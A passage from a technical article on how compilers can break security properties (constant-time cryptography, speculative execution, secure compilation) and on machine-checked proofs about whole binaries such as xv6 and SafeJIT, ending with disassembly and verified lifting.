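uint32_t mask = -b;                   /* all zeros or all ones */
x = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask);
```

Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte found that Clang 5.0, LLVM's C compiler, turned this pattern into the equivalent of `if (b) x = y` with the options `-O2 -m32 -march=i686`.

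*Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, June 2024) reported a practical attack based on the same kind of change. Kyber is a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, which the US standards institute NIST has since standardised as ML-KEM. One of its functions expands a secret 256-bit message into 256 numbers, each either 0 or 1665, and the reference code used a mask to select between them. Clang 15 to 18 for x86 replaced the mask with a branch at `-Os` and `-O1`, and also at `-O2` and `-O3` if the user had switched off vectorisation, which processes several array elements with one instruction.

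According to PQShield, the company where Purnal found the leak, the function runs once per decryption, and each decryption takes more than 100,000 processor cycles. Purnal's demonstration still recovered a complete ML-KEM 512 key in less than ten minutes on a laptop, using only the total time of each decryption.

Kyber's developers moved the selection into a separate source file so that Clang could no longer infer that the mask had only two possible values. In the same discussion, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether this would fail under `-flto`, an option that lets the compiler optimise across files. He preferred to combine the secret bit with a global variable that always contains zero but is declared `volatile` in C, so the compiler must assume its value might change at any time.

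Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how widespread such leaks are. They tried to build eight cryptographic libraries for six processor families with GCC 5 to 13 and LLVM 5 to 18, at up to seven optimisation levels, and got 5,716 working binaries. They ran each cryptographic function with different secret keys and compared the instructions executed and the memory addresses accessed. After filtering out leaks already present in the source, they found at least one branch that depended on a secret in 429 binaries (7.5%) and at least one memory access that did in 368 (6.4%). The true numbers could be higher, because the tests used only eight runs per function and did not cover every path.

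One affected library was HACL\*, whose source code has been formally proved free of such leaks. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM 13 to 15 added branches to its elliptic-curve code at every optimisation level except `-O0`, which switches most optimisations off. Leaks were more common on RISC-V, MIPS and 32-bit x86 than on the processors in most PCs and phones, probably because library developers check their code mainly on the latter.

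In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced the leaks to individual optimisations by comparing LLVM 12 with 18 and GCC 9 with 13. LLVM recognises the mask arithmetic and replaces it with an internal instruction called `select`. This is harmless if the code generator later turns `select` into a conditional move, but other optimisations may turn it into a branch first. GCC rarely rewrites masks, and in their tests it added branches only to code that used C's conditional operator, `a ? b : c`.

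| Compiler | Optimisation | How it adds a branch | Option to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Loop unswitching | Moves a choice out of a loop and makes two copies of the loop | `-mllvm --unswitch-threshold=1` |
| LLVM | Loop vectorisation | May turn choices inside the vectorised loop into branches | `-fno-vectorize` |
| LLVM | Conditional-move conversion | Replaces conditional moves with branches that it expects to be faster | `-mllvm --x86-cmov-converter=false -mllvm --disable-cgp-select2branch=true` |
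| GCC | Loop unswitching | Moves a choice out of a loop, as in LLVM | `-fno-unswitch-loops` |
| GCC | Jump threading | Merges overlapping conditions before GCC can make them branch-free | `-fno-thread-jumps` |
| GCC | Path splitting | Copies the end of a loop into both sides of a choice | `-fno-split-paths` |

With these options, Geimer and Maurice found no remaining leaks introduced by the compiler in the constant-time programs they tested. The average slowdown was 3.3% for one library under LLVM and around 1% or less in the other cases, all within measurement noise. They note that other optimisations might cause leaks they didn't see. The LLVM options need to be used together. One BearSSL routine was safe only with vectorisation off, but in Kyber `-fno-vectorize` alone removes the vectorised code and leaves the branch.

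Schneider and colleagues found leaks even with optimisation turned off (`-O0`), such as a branch that GCC added to Botan's 128-bit addition on MIPS and 32-bit x86. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes exploitable leaks at low optimisation settings in Kyber and HQC, another key-agreement scheme. Compilers translated division by a constant into a division instruction whose duration depends on the numbers involved. A checker that looks only for branches and addresses would miss these leaks.

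It would be better for programmers to tell the compiler which choices must stay branch-free. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents a function for Clang, `__builtin_ct_select`, that LLVM's optimisations would have to leave intact. In May 2026 the proposal, LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026), was still open and failing one of its own tests, and the release notes for LLVM 23 don't list it. Tatham (2025), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, points out that even with this function, the guarantee may require a mode called DIT on Arm processors, in which the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on their data.

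### Speculative execution

The definition of constant-time assumes that a processor executes only the instructions that the program prescribes. Modern processors also guess. While they wait for the outcome of a branch, they continue along the likelier path, and cancel the results if the guess was wrong. The cancelled instructions can still leave traces in the cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. Attacks that exploit this go by the name of Spectre. The following line shows how they work:

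```c
if (i < 4)
    y = table[digits[i] * 64];
```

Suppose an attacker chooses `i`, and a secret follows the public array `digits` in memory. If `i` is 6, the program should do nothing. But a processor that predicts the condition will be true reads a secret byte beyond the array, then loads from an address in `table` that depends on that byte. It later cancels both steps, but the loaded part of `table` remains in the cache, and the attacker can work out the byte by timing later accesses. The code is constant-time by the ordinary definition, because the read beyond the array never happens in the execution model that definition uses.

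Speculative constant-time is a stronger property that gives the attacker control of the guesses. If $d$ is a sequence of guesses, $x$ the public input and $s$ and $t$ two secrets, it requires

$$\forall x, s, t, d:\quad \mathrm{leak}(x, s, d) = \mathrm{leak}(x, t, d)$$

A proof that a compiler preserves ordinary constant-time doesn't establish that it preserves speculative constant-time, which is a stronger property. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (2025) gives examples of programs that are speculative constant-time in the source but lose the property when GCC or Jasmin compiles them.

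Programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait for the branch, but this slows the program. They can also write `digits[i & 3]`, which keeps the index in range even if the processor guesses wrong. However, if `i` is unsigned, it is already between 0 and 3 whenever the condition holds, so a correct compiler may delete `& 3` as redundant, for the same reason that it removes the wipe in `check`.

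### When secrecy depends on several possible behaviours

Suppose the lock displays one digit after a failed attempt, and the source program allows it to be any digit, whatever the secret is. The display then reveals nothing about the secret. If the compiled program always displays the secret's first digit, it still satisfies the correctness theorem, because the source program allows that digit too.

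A language may allow newly allocated memory to contain arbitrary values. In practice, the memory often contains whatever was last stored there, which might be a secret code that nobody erased.

Secrecy here means that $\mathrm{Out}_S(s) = \mathrm{Out}_S(t)$ for any two secrets $s$ and $t$, where $\mathrm{Out}_S(s)$ is the set of outputs that the source program can produce with secret $s$. The compiler theorem guarantees only that the compiled program's outputs satisfy $\mathrm{Out}_C(s) \subseteq \mathrm{Out}_S(s)$, so $\mathrm{Out}_C(s)$ and $\mathrm{Out}_C(t)$ can be different subsets of the same set. Removing runs can't violate the constant-time property, because it requires every pair of runs to leak the same information.

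Cryptographic security also depends on probabilities. If the source picks a key at random from $2^{256}$ values, a compiled program that always picks the same key behaves in a way the source allows, but it offers no security. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues proved that the Jasmin compiler avoids this problem, and applied the result to an implementation of ML-KEM that the messenger Signal uses.

Cryptographers define the security of ML-KEM through a game. The attacker receives a public key, a ciphertext and a value that is either the secret inside the ciphertext or a random one, and has to say which. The attacker may have any other ciphertext decrypted along the way. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the measure of an attack is its advantage:

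$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{the attacker wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Earlier work had shown that no attacker with limited computing time can have more than a very small advantage against the Jasmin source, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The new theorem states that for a source program $P$, its compiled version $Q$ and any attacker $\mathcal{A}$ in this game,

$$\mathrm{Adv}(P, \mathcal{A}) = \mathrm{Adv}(Q, \mathcal{A})$$

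The same attacker has exactly the same advantage, so compilation adds no loss to the security bound.

Jasmin's earlier correctness theorem was too weak to prove this because it covered only programs that terminate and did not directly compare probabilities. ML-KEM generates some of its numbers by drawing random values until one is suitable, with no fixed limit on the number of draws. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues therefore proved that the source and compiled programs request the same random values in the same order and produce matching results for every possible draw. Each outcome therefore has the same probability in both programs. The new proof did not change the compiler's output. The trusted base still includes Jasmin's preprocessor, the printer that writes the assembly text, the model of x86-64 and the earlier security proof, which uses a different proof assistant.

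The attacker in this theorem can use the scheme only through its official functions, and can't measure time or influence the cache. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Purnal's attack on Kyber, even though Kyber and ML-KEM are essentially the same scheme. Users of the Jasmin version rely on the separate proof of constant-time preservation for protection against timing attacks.

### Hostile code linked with the compiled program

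In many languages a module can keep a variable private, so that only the module's own functions can read it. Machine code usually has no such barrier. If the lock's software loads a plug-in, the plug-in can read any address in the same process, even though no program in the source language could.

Full abstraction is a demanding answer to this problem. Two modules $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent, written $P \simeq Q$, if no surrounding program can tell them apart. A compiler is fully abstract if

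$$P \simeq_{\text{source}} Q \iff [\![P]\!] \simeq_{\text{machine}} [\![Q]\!]$$

where $[\![P]\!]$ is the compiled version of $P$. Take two modules that differ only in a private number that none of their functions reveals. They are equivalent in the source, so the compiled versions have to be indistinguishable even to hostile machine code. An ordinary compiler fails this test, because the plug-in can simply read the number from memory.

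With a fully abstract compiler, programmers need to consider only attackers written in their own language, but the compiler must enforce every barrier in that language at run time. It may need to isolate the module's memory, clear registers before returning and check the arguments of every call. It must also hide harmless differences, such as those between two sorting routines that leave different values in unused registers. Special hardware helps. Barthe's survey mentions full-abstraction proofs for machines whose pointers carry permissions that programs cannot forge.

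Critics object that indistinguishability isn't what users want from a compiler. Suppose a source function takes a Boolean, but its machine-code version can receive any number. A compiler could add the same code to every module, which opens the door if the argument is neither 0 nor 1. Equivalent modules would remain equivalent, because they would all respond to a bad argument in the same way, and different modules would still differ on valid arguments. The compiler could thus be fully abstract and still let any plug-in open the door. Barthe cites Patrignani and Garg's example of a fully abstract compiler that fails to preserve confidentiality.

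The alternative, robust property preservation, begins with the properties that users care about. For every module $P$ and every property $\pi$ in a chosen class, it requires

$$(\forall A_S:\ A_S[P] \models \pi) \;\Rightarrow\; (\forall A_T:\ A_T[[\![P]\!]] \models \pi)$$

Here the source attacker $A_S$ is any surrounding source program, the machine-code attacker $A_T$ is any surrounding machine code, and $\models$ means "has the property". The condition requires that if no source attacker can make the module violate $\pi$, no machine-code attacker can either. The compiler that opens the door fails this condition for the property "the door opens only on a match".

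Its strength depends on the class of properties it covers. Preserving safety properties of single runs, such as the one about the door, doesn't protect secrets. Confidentiality requires a class that includes comparisons between runs, which makes the proof harder. For a single run, the compiler's developers have to show that a source attacker could have produced the same bad behaviour as the machine-code attacker. For confidentiality, they have to show that a single source attacker could reproduce two or more runs.

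Robust preservation seems more useful than full abstraction to a maker who has to deliver a particular guarantee, because a buyer can see which properties it covers. Full abstraction fits better when the goal is that nobody can tell two implementations apart. Neither covers timing unless the model includes it, and neither prevents someone who has the machine from reading secrets out of the binary.

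### Choosing a preserving compiler, assembly or a binary check

For new cryptographic code that targets x86-64, ARMv7 or RISC-V, Jasmin is the strongest option available. The modified CompCert is an option for existing C code, though its output runs somewhat slower. A buyer should ask which version of CompCert built the product, because the constant-time proof doesn't apply to the unmodified compiler.

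Hand-written assembly avoids the compiler. Bernstein considers separate assembly files the most convincing way to stop compilers from interfering. He cites Amazon's s2n-bignum library, where a machine-checked proof covers the assembly code of a widely used key-exchange function. Teams have to write and check such code separately for each processor family, so it makes most sense for small routines that rarely change. Programmers can still write a secret-dependent branch into the assembly themselves.

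Most teams will have to keep their C code and their compiler, so they should check the binary. Checking LLVM's intermediate code is not enough, because *Binsec/Rel* (2022), which analyses binaries directly, found leaks that Clang introduced only in its last stages. TIMECOP is easier to use. It runs the program and reports branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, but it can miss leaks on paths that the test run doesn't take. In 2024 Bernstein announced that the SUPERCOP benchmarking project was applying TIMECOP automatically to 1,307 cryptographic implementations. *FreeSBee* (2026) combines a static timing analysis of the binary with a statistical test of whether any remaining variation in running time is related to secrets.

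Teams need to repeat these checks whenever they change the compiler or its options, even if the source stays the same. Geimer and Maurice compiled the same Kyber function with LLVM 12 and LLVM 18, and only the newer compiler introduced a leak.

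## Proving properties of the shipped binary directly

Tools such as TIMECOP check a compiled file for particular faults. The proofs about xv6 and the 123 libraries instead establish general theorems about how the file's bytes behave on a formal model of the processor, so the build toolchain doesn't have to be trusted. However, the processor model has to be correct, and the proof has to account for every instruction.

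For years this confined the method to short pieces of code. Islaris, the state of the art in 2022, verified fragments of Arm and RISC-V machine code. In autumn 2026, four projects that relied heavily on AI models published proofs about whole programs.

### From bytes to a theorem

Sail is a widely used language for processor models. A Sail model specifies what each instruction does to registers and memory, in a notation close to the pseudocode in processor manuals. Tools can turn the model into an emulator that runs real software, or into definitions for a proof assistant, so people can test the same model that the proofs rely on. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted a Sail model as its formal specification.

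In such a model, even an addition takes many steps, because the processor has to fetch the instruction, check that it may execute it, decode it, read a register and write the result. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a proof about a small JavaScript engine that needs 487 steps to show that one form of the addition instruction performs an addition. The proof does this once for all registers and constants, then reuses the resulting rule. The engine's RISC-V version needed 87 such rules and its x86-64 version needed 474.

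A proof also needs a model of whatever surrounds the processor. For an operating-system kernel, that means shared memory, devices and power failures. For an ordinary program, it means the operating system. Ebner's model covers twelve system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, and any of them except the two exit calls may fail. It represents a crash as a state with no next step. If the program touches forbidden memory or reaches an illegal instruction, the model has no rule for continuing. "Never crashes" then has a short definition:

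$$\forall a, f, \sigma_0, c:\quad \mathrm{Init}(\mathit{file}, a, f, \sigma_0) \wedge \mathrm{Reach}(\sigma_0, c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{NotStuck}(c)$$

Here $a$ is the command line, $f$ the contents of the file system, $\sigma_0$ a state in which Linux has just loaded the binary, and $c$ any state reachable from $\sigma_0$. $\mathrm{NotStuck}(c)$ means the program has exited or can take another step. The JavaScript code to run is one of the files in $f$, so the theorem covers every JavaScript program.

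Nobody could prove such a theorem for a multi-core machine by going through every possible order of events. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid this in their framework, MachCSL, by using the ownership rules of separation logic. Consider a function that takes a lock, adds one to a shared counter and releases the lock. The addition may compile to three instructions, which load the counter, add one and store the result. If two cores did this at the same time, both might load 5 and store 6, and one increment would vanish. The proof attaches the following rule to the lock:

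$$\exists v:\ \mathit{lock} \mapsto v * \big((v = 0 * \exists n:\ \mathit{count} \mapsto n) \vee v = 1\big)$$

While the lock's memory cell contains 0, the lock owns the counter. A core takes the lock with an instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 0, the code running on that core now owns the counter. No other code can own it until this code gives it back, so the proof can treat the three instructions as if the other cores did not exist.

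Machine code has jumps rather than functions that return, and the processor never stops executing. A MachCSL specification therefore has the form "if it is safe to continue at the return address, it is safe to start here". Chaining these specifications shows that it is safe to switch the machine on.

A specification in this logic can accidentally set requirements that no caller can meet, such as owning the same memory cell twice. Proving such a specification achieves nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rule this out for the whole system with an adequacy theorem. To apply it, the developers have to show that all the ownership rules hold at power-on for the actual bytes of the kernel and the disk. The result is a statement about the machine model that doesn't mention ownership.

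The theorem must also be about the right file. SafeJIT's proofs use a list of decoded instructions that an unverified script generates. For the RISC-V version, Lean's checker compares this list with the raw bytes of the executable, which takes about 80 seconds.

### How a division by 360 disappears

A proof about a binary has to justify compiler optimizations that don't appear in the source. The xv6 kernel keeps its processes in an array called `proc`, with 360 bytes per entry. To find the index of the entry at address `p`, the C code computes `p - proc`. C defines the result as a number of entries, so the compiled program has to divide the difference in bytes by 360. Division is slow, so GCC replaces it with a shift and a multiplication.

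Since $360 = 8 \times 45$, GCC first shifts the number right by three bits, which divides it by 8. It then has to divide by 45, and does so by multiplying by

$$m = 5{,}738{,}987{,}045{,}154{,}082{,}725, \qquad 45m = 14 \cdot 2^{64} + 1$$

A 64-bit register keeps only the remainder after division by $2^{64}$, so $45m$ leaves 1. In other words, $m$ is the inverse of 45 modulo $2^{64}$. For an entry that starts 720 bytes into the array, the calculation goes as follows:

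1. The shift gives $720 / 8 = 90$.
2. The multiplication gives $90m = 2 \cdot 45m = 28 \cdot 2^{64} + 2$.
3. The register drops the multiple of $2^{64}$ and keeps 2.

This is correct because $720 / 360 = 2$. Similarly, for any difference of $360k$ bytes, the register ends up with $k$.

The trick fails if the difference isn't a multiple of 360. For a difference of 728 bytes, the shift gives 91 and the multiplication leaves the register holding $m + 2$, a number above five quintillion. GCC is allowed to ignore this case because C leaves the subtraction undefined unless both pointers refer to the same array. But the machine instructions produce a result for every input, so the binary proof has to establish that `p` is a multiple of 360 bytes from the start of the array, and that multiplying by $m$ then gives the right answer.

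A source proof also has to show that `p` points to an entry, but the result then follows from C's definition. GCC chooses the constant $m$ during compilation. If it had chosen the wrong one, the binary proof would fail but the source proof would still succeed.

### Four proofs about whole programs

| Project | File | Modelled machine | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Kernel and initial disk image | Eight RISC-V cores, devices, power failures | The kernel keeps its internal rules, and certain shell commands print only what they should |
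| 123 libraries (Anthropic) | A library with its fuzz harness | One Linux process on RISC-V | Normal termination for every input below 64 MB |
| SafeJIT (Ebner) | JavaScript engine | One Linux process on RISC-V or x86-64 | No crash on any input |
| Zellic and V12 (Leip) | Program linked with glibc | One Linux process on a particular x86 processor | Every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way |

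xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 180 lines per instruction, and took 102 days, including the work on MachCSL. Claude did much of the writing, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, and their prompts came to about three times the length of their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification, which makes the result more encouraging for ordinary software than a proof about purpose-built code would be.

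The theorem about xv6 covers pipes between commands and files that survive a power cut. It also covers a user running an unverified program in a sandbox. The console may then show anything until the next reboot, but the kernel stays intact. If the user overwrites the shell by typing `echo xx > /sh`, only the guarantee about the kernel's internal rules remains.

Anthropic carried out its library study with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where existing fuzz tests feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical binary at 18,000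 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, less than a fifth of the figure for xv6, probably because the property is narrower and there is only one thread.

While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. OpenNET's examples include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In one case, the study went beyond crashes and proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its data format.

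The library binaries contain musl, a compact C library, whereas most Linux programs use glibc. Leip explains that glibc on x86 is harder, partly because it executes around ten times as many distinct instructions before a simple C program reaches its `main` function as musl does on RISC-V. glibc also contains several versions of common functions and chooses between them according to the processor. On the processor that Leip's team used, glibc's string comparison function has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14, including four jumps.

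A different x86 processor could run different code from the same file, so the theorem covers only one processor model. The project began in mid-September 2026 and published its first proof on 30 October. The theorem allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before `main`, but restricts what it can print if it does.

SafeJIT has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote the engine, the proofs and the paper in four weeks, guided by one researcher, Ebner. The most important intervention came on the fifth day, when Ebner noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic. The agents then had to convert about 28,000 lines. Unlike xv6, the engine was written to be verified. For example, it has its own small C library and reserves a fixed 64 MB for its stack so that the proof can rule out overflow.

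SafeJIT's x86-64 proof uses the processor model from *sail-x86*, which Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) developed with Claude. The model covers 4,043 of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual. For every instruction, Claude also wrote a test that compares the model with a real processor. The test for an instruction such as addition covers all 900 pairs of 30 chosen values at each operand size. Ueyama and Shinagawa then booted Linux, Windows 95 and other systems on the model, which exposed errors that the instruction tests had missed. They also found a mistake in Intel's manual.

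### Whether verified compilers are still needed

A verified compiler might seem unnecessary if a proof about the binary covers everything the compiler did. According to Colias Group (2025), seL4 didn't use CompCert because CompCert produces slower code than GCC, and its logic and definition of C differ from those in the seL4 proofs. A binary proof also avoids these problems.

Ebner objects that some programs contain a compiler. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler, such as the one in every major web browser, translates parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. SafeJIT's interpreter records the types of value that each operation has handled. If an addition has only handled small integers, the compiler generates a fast integer addition, preceded by a guard that returns control to the interpreter if another type turns up. The compiler leaves out guards that earlier ones make redundant.

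If the compiler leaves out a guard that is still needed, the generated code may treat a number as the address of an array and read or write whatever is there. Attackers look for such mistakes. According to Ebner, every Chrome exploit caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and 60% of these exploits relied on bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

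None of the generated code exists when the proof is complete. The theorem about the file therefore has to cover all the code that the engine could ever generate, from any JavaScript program and any record of types. SafeJIT's proof does this in two parts:

1. The agents rewrote the JIT compiler as a function in Lean and proved that its output is safe to run, for every well-formed input.
2. They proved that the compiler inside the binary writes exactly the same instructions as the Lean function.

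The first part is an ordinary compiler proof, except that it only has to establish safety. If the generated code wrongly treats a value as an integer, it may compute a wrong number but can't crash, so the proof leaves out integer types. The code reads an array's length and address without checking them again, so the proof must show that anything the compiler treats as an array is one. The engine makes each page of generated code read-only before running it and never changes it again, so a proof about the code stays valid.

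Ebner's argument seems right for browsers, database engines and other software that generates code. It doesn't show that xv6 needs a verified compiler, because the two files contain all the code xv6 runs in the theorem about shell commands. For software like xv6, the choice between a verified compiler and a binary proof depends more on how often the code changes, because agents have to repair a binary proof after every rebuild.

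A team can also keep a source-level proof and test what the proof assumes. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for use inside the Linux kernel, with a proof about its C code. Its developers compiled the C with an ordinary compiler and ran the result on about 64 million altered certificates. It never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Such testing takes much less work than a binary proof, but it can't rule out failures on untested inputs.

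### What these proofs leave out

Errors in the machine model are the most serious weakness, because they carry over into the proof. An overly optimistic model had hidden both bugs found in SafeJIT during verification. Processors keep recently used instructions in a cache, so after a JIT compiler writes new code, a RISC-V processor may keep executing the old bytes until the program requests a flush. The first version of Ebner's model had no instruction cache, so it hid one of the bugs. The engine requested the flush but didn't check whether the request had succeeded before running the new code.

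The other bug was that SafeJIT stores pointers in 48 bits, but some RISC-V systems can use addresses up to $2^{56}$. The model included the assumption that Linux places all memory at low addresses, which fit in 48 bits. The engine would have cut off the top bits of a longer address and accessed the wrong memory.

Ebner found both problems within minutes by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions. Once the machine model was corrected, the existing proofs failed at the faulty code.

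The tools that translate Sail models have errors too. One translator omitted a pair of parentheses, which made every floating-point register in the RISC-V model eight bits wide. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found another bug in the same translator.

Even a perfect model describes only how the processor is supposed to behave. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a multi-core design that executes instructions out of order allows only behaviour that a simpler, in-order model allows. During this work, AI agents found a case in which the out-of-order design exposed forbidden behaviour. The proof covers only the design, so a manufactured chip may still have defects.

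All four theorems also fix details that vary between real computers. The xv6 model lets cores delay their writes and reorder their reads, but the RISC-V standard permits more reordering, so some processors could behave in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The other three proofs assume a single-threaded program. SafeJIT's x86-64 proof also assumes the default floating-point settings. Leip's proof assumes that nobody has changed glibc's tuning options, and that the small library Linux adds to every process is either absent or identical to the one on the test system.

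Linking matters even more in practice. The three proofs about ordinary programs cover statically linked files, which include the C library. Most Linux programs use dynamic linking, so a routine system update can replace code that a proof would need to cover.

The properties are also limited. A proof that the door lock's binary never crashes would establish property 1, no forbidden memory access, at least as far as the model detects such access. SafeJIT's final theorem, for instance, doesn't exclude writing to the wrong object within memory that the program may use, although the proof rules this out along the way. Even with such a proof, the lock could still accept every code, leak the secret through its running time or leave a copy of it in memory.

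A binary proof could cover the two leaks, because its model already includes the compiled code's branches and memory addresses. But someone still has to state and prove the constant-time property, which is that runs differing only in secret data take the same branches and access the same addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not done so for xv6, and Ebner excludes timing leaks and speculative execution from SafeJIT's theorem.

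These theorems often don't guarantee progress either. SafeJIT could loop forever without violating its theorem, and xv6 could stay silent without violating its own. Anthropic's theorems require termination, but a lock should run forever, so the useful guarantee would be that it eventually responds to every attempt.

### Reading the theorem before relying on it

A buyer can start by checking that the proof contains the bytes of the file the supplier ships, or a cryptographic hash of them. The buyer should also ask how the bytes got into the proof. For SafeJIT's RISC-V version, Lean checks this step, but the x86-64 theorem relies on an unproved script to extract the program from the executable.

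The starting conditions, $\mathrm{Init}$ in SafeJIT's theorem, should describe the buyer's own processor, operating system and settings. At least one state must also satisfy them, because otherwise the theorem would be true of any program. Ebner has shown that suitable register values exist, but not that a complete starting state does. Running the program and seeing it work is reasonable evidence that the model's conditions are consistent, but doesn't prove it.

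The machine model should get a hostile review from a person or a different AI model that didn't help write it. The reviewer should ask what happens when a system call fails, where memory can be located, and which parts of the hardware the model omits. A model that has booted real operating systems and matched real processors in tests is a much better basis than one that has only been used in a proof.

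The buyer can test how strong the guarantee is by trying to think of a bad program that satisfies it. For example, a lock's software could be proved never to crash and still open the lock for everyone. If that is unacceptable, the buyer needs a theorem about what the lock does.

Finally, somebody other than the supplier should run the proof checker and list the axioms. The flaw that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's theorem affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. SafeJIT's proofs don't use `native_decide`, Lean's general command for proof by running compiled code, but they rely on one compiled checker for facts about bit patterns. Each use of that checker appears among the axioms. Running a second, independently written proof checker also helps, because disagreements between checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). These checks require access to the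 proof. The proofs about the 123 libraries, xv6 and the glibc program are public, but Ebner had not yet released SafeJIT's when the paper appeared.

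## Disassembly and decompilation: what they reveal and what they can prove

The people who proved theorems about whole binaries also had the source code, but buyers, auditors and attackers often have only the binary. Disassembly turns its bytes back into readable instructions, and decompilation reconstructs something like source code from them. Both can expose the maker's secrets. Proving from the bytes alone that a program has some property is much harder.

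### What a reader learns about the door lock

Disassembly reads the file without changing it, so every theorem about its bytes stays true. For `check`, that includes memory safety, the rule that only a match produces a "yes", and constant-time execution. That last property is defined against an attacker who doesn't know the secret but may know the program.

The maker can still lose the secrecy of the door code, which no theorem covered. Suppose `load_secret` takes the code from a constant in the file instead of from protected storage. Anyone who disassembles the file can find the digits, say 7294, type them in and open the door. Property 2 (yes only on a match) still holds, because 7294 matches.

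Property 3 (running time independent of the secret) also holds, but it is now trivial because this file has only one secret. Even a loop that stops at the first wrong digit would satisfy it.

Storing a cryptographic hash of the access code wouldn't help, because a reader can hash all 10,000 codes and see which one matches. A reader can also find a key shared by every device, a hidden master code or a secret algorithm. The safest design is to give each lock its own secret, keep it out of the file and assume that attackers know everything else. Some makers encrypt or scramble their program code to slow readers down, but the processor still needs the real instructions to run it.

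### Seven bytes with two meanings

An auditor who wants to prove something about a binary first has to know which instructions it contains. On x86 this is surprisingly difficult. As McCamant (2006), in *A Machine-Checked Safety Proof for a CISC-Compatible SFI Technique*, explains, x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any byte, so a processor that starts in the middle of one instruction reads a different series of instructions. Take these seven bytes:

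`EB 01 E8 31 C0 C3 90`

The simplest kind of disassembler decodes one instruction after another from the start. The processor follows the jump instead:

| Bytes | Read in order | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| `EB 01` | Jump ahead by one byte | Jump ahead by one byte |
| `E8` | Call a function; the next four bytes give the distance | Skipped |
| `31 C0` | Part of the call | Set register `eax` to 0 |
| `C3` | Part of the call | Return |
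| `90` | Part of the call | Never reached |

Functions normally return their result in `eax`, so a lock routine made of these bytes would always return "no". The straight reading shows a call to a distant function and no return instruction.

A disassembler that follows jumps gets this example right. But many jumps go to an address that the program computes as it runs, for instance when it calls a function through a pointer. Even an ordinary return is a computed jump, because it goes to an address stored on the stack, which a faulty write may have replaced. Verbeek, Bockenek and colleagues (2022), in *Formally Verified Lifting of C-Compiled x86-64 Binaries*, describe why this makes disassembly circular. A tool has to know where the jumps lead to find out which instructions can run, but it has to analyse the instructions to find out where the jumps lead. No tool can solve this problem for every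 binary.

In one of their examples, the program takes an address from a table and stores it where register `edi` points, writes the number 1 where `esi` points, and then jumps to the address stored where `edi` points. If both registers point to the same place, the 1 overwrites the address and the program jumps to address 1, in the middle of its first instruction. That instruction compares a register with the number `C3`, and the byte `C3` on its own means "return". The code can therefore execute a return instruction that does not appear in its listing, and attackers build exploits out of such fragments.

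A correct list of instructions still lacks the names and types from the source code. The number 4,198,400 in a binary could be a quantity or the address of a function. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that calling conventions show which registers may carry a function's arguments, but not whether they hold integers, pointers or parts of a larger structure.

### Lifting a binary with a proof

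Lifting means translating machine code into a higher-level form for analysis. Verbeek and colleagues' lifter tries to prove that its account of a program leaves out no possible path. It works as follows:

1. It starts at the program's entry point with the facts known there, such as where the return address is.
2. It decodes one instruction and calculates what must be true afterwards. If it can't tell whether two pointers refer to the same memory, it considers each case.
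3. It works out every address that could come next and adds a link to each.
4. When two paths meet, it merges their facts. If $a$ is 3 on one path and 4 on the other, it keeps $3 \le a \le 4$. It continues until nothing changes.

The result is a graph in which every instruction $i$ has a small theorem of its own:

$$\{P\}\ \ i\ \ \{Q_1 \vee Q_2 \vee \dots \vee Q_k\}$$

If the facts $P$ hold before the instruction, one of the listed sets of facts $Q_1, \dots, Q_k$ holds after it. The graph contains every path the program can take, and perhaps some it can't. In the two-register example, it includes the unexpected jump to address 1.

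A successful lift proves that functions don't overwrite their own return addresses, that they restore the registers they are supposed to, and that computed jumps go only to a known set of addresses. An auditor needs these facts to trust the disassembly, but they don't show that a lock accepts only the right code. *IsaBIL* (2025) also distinguishes verifying the lifting from verifying what the program does.

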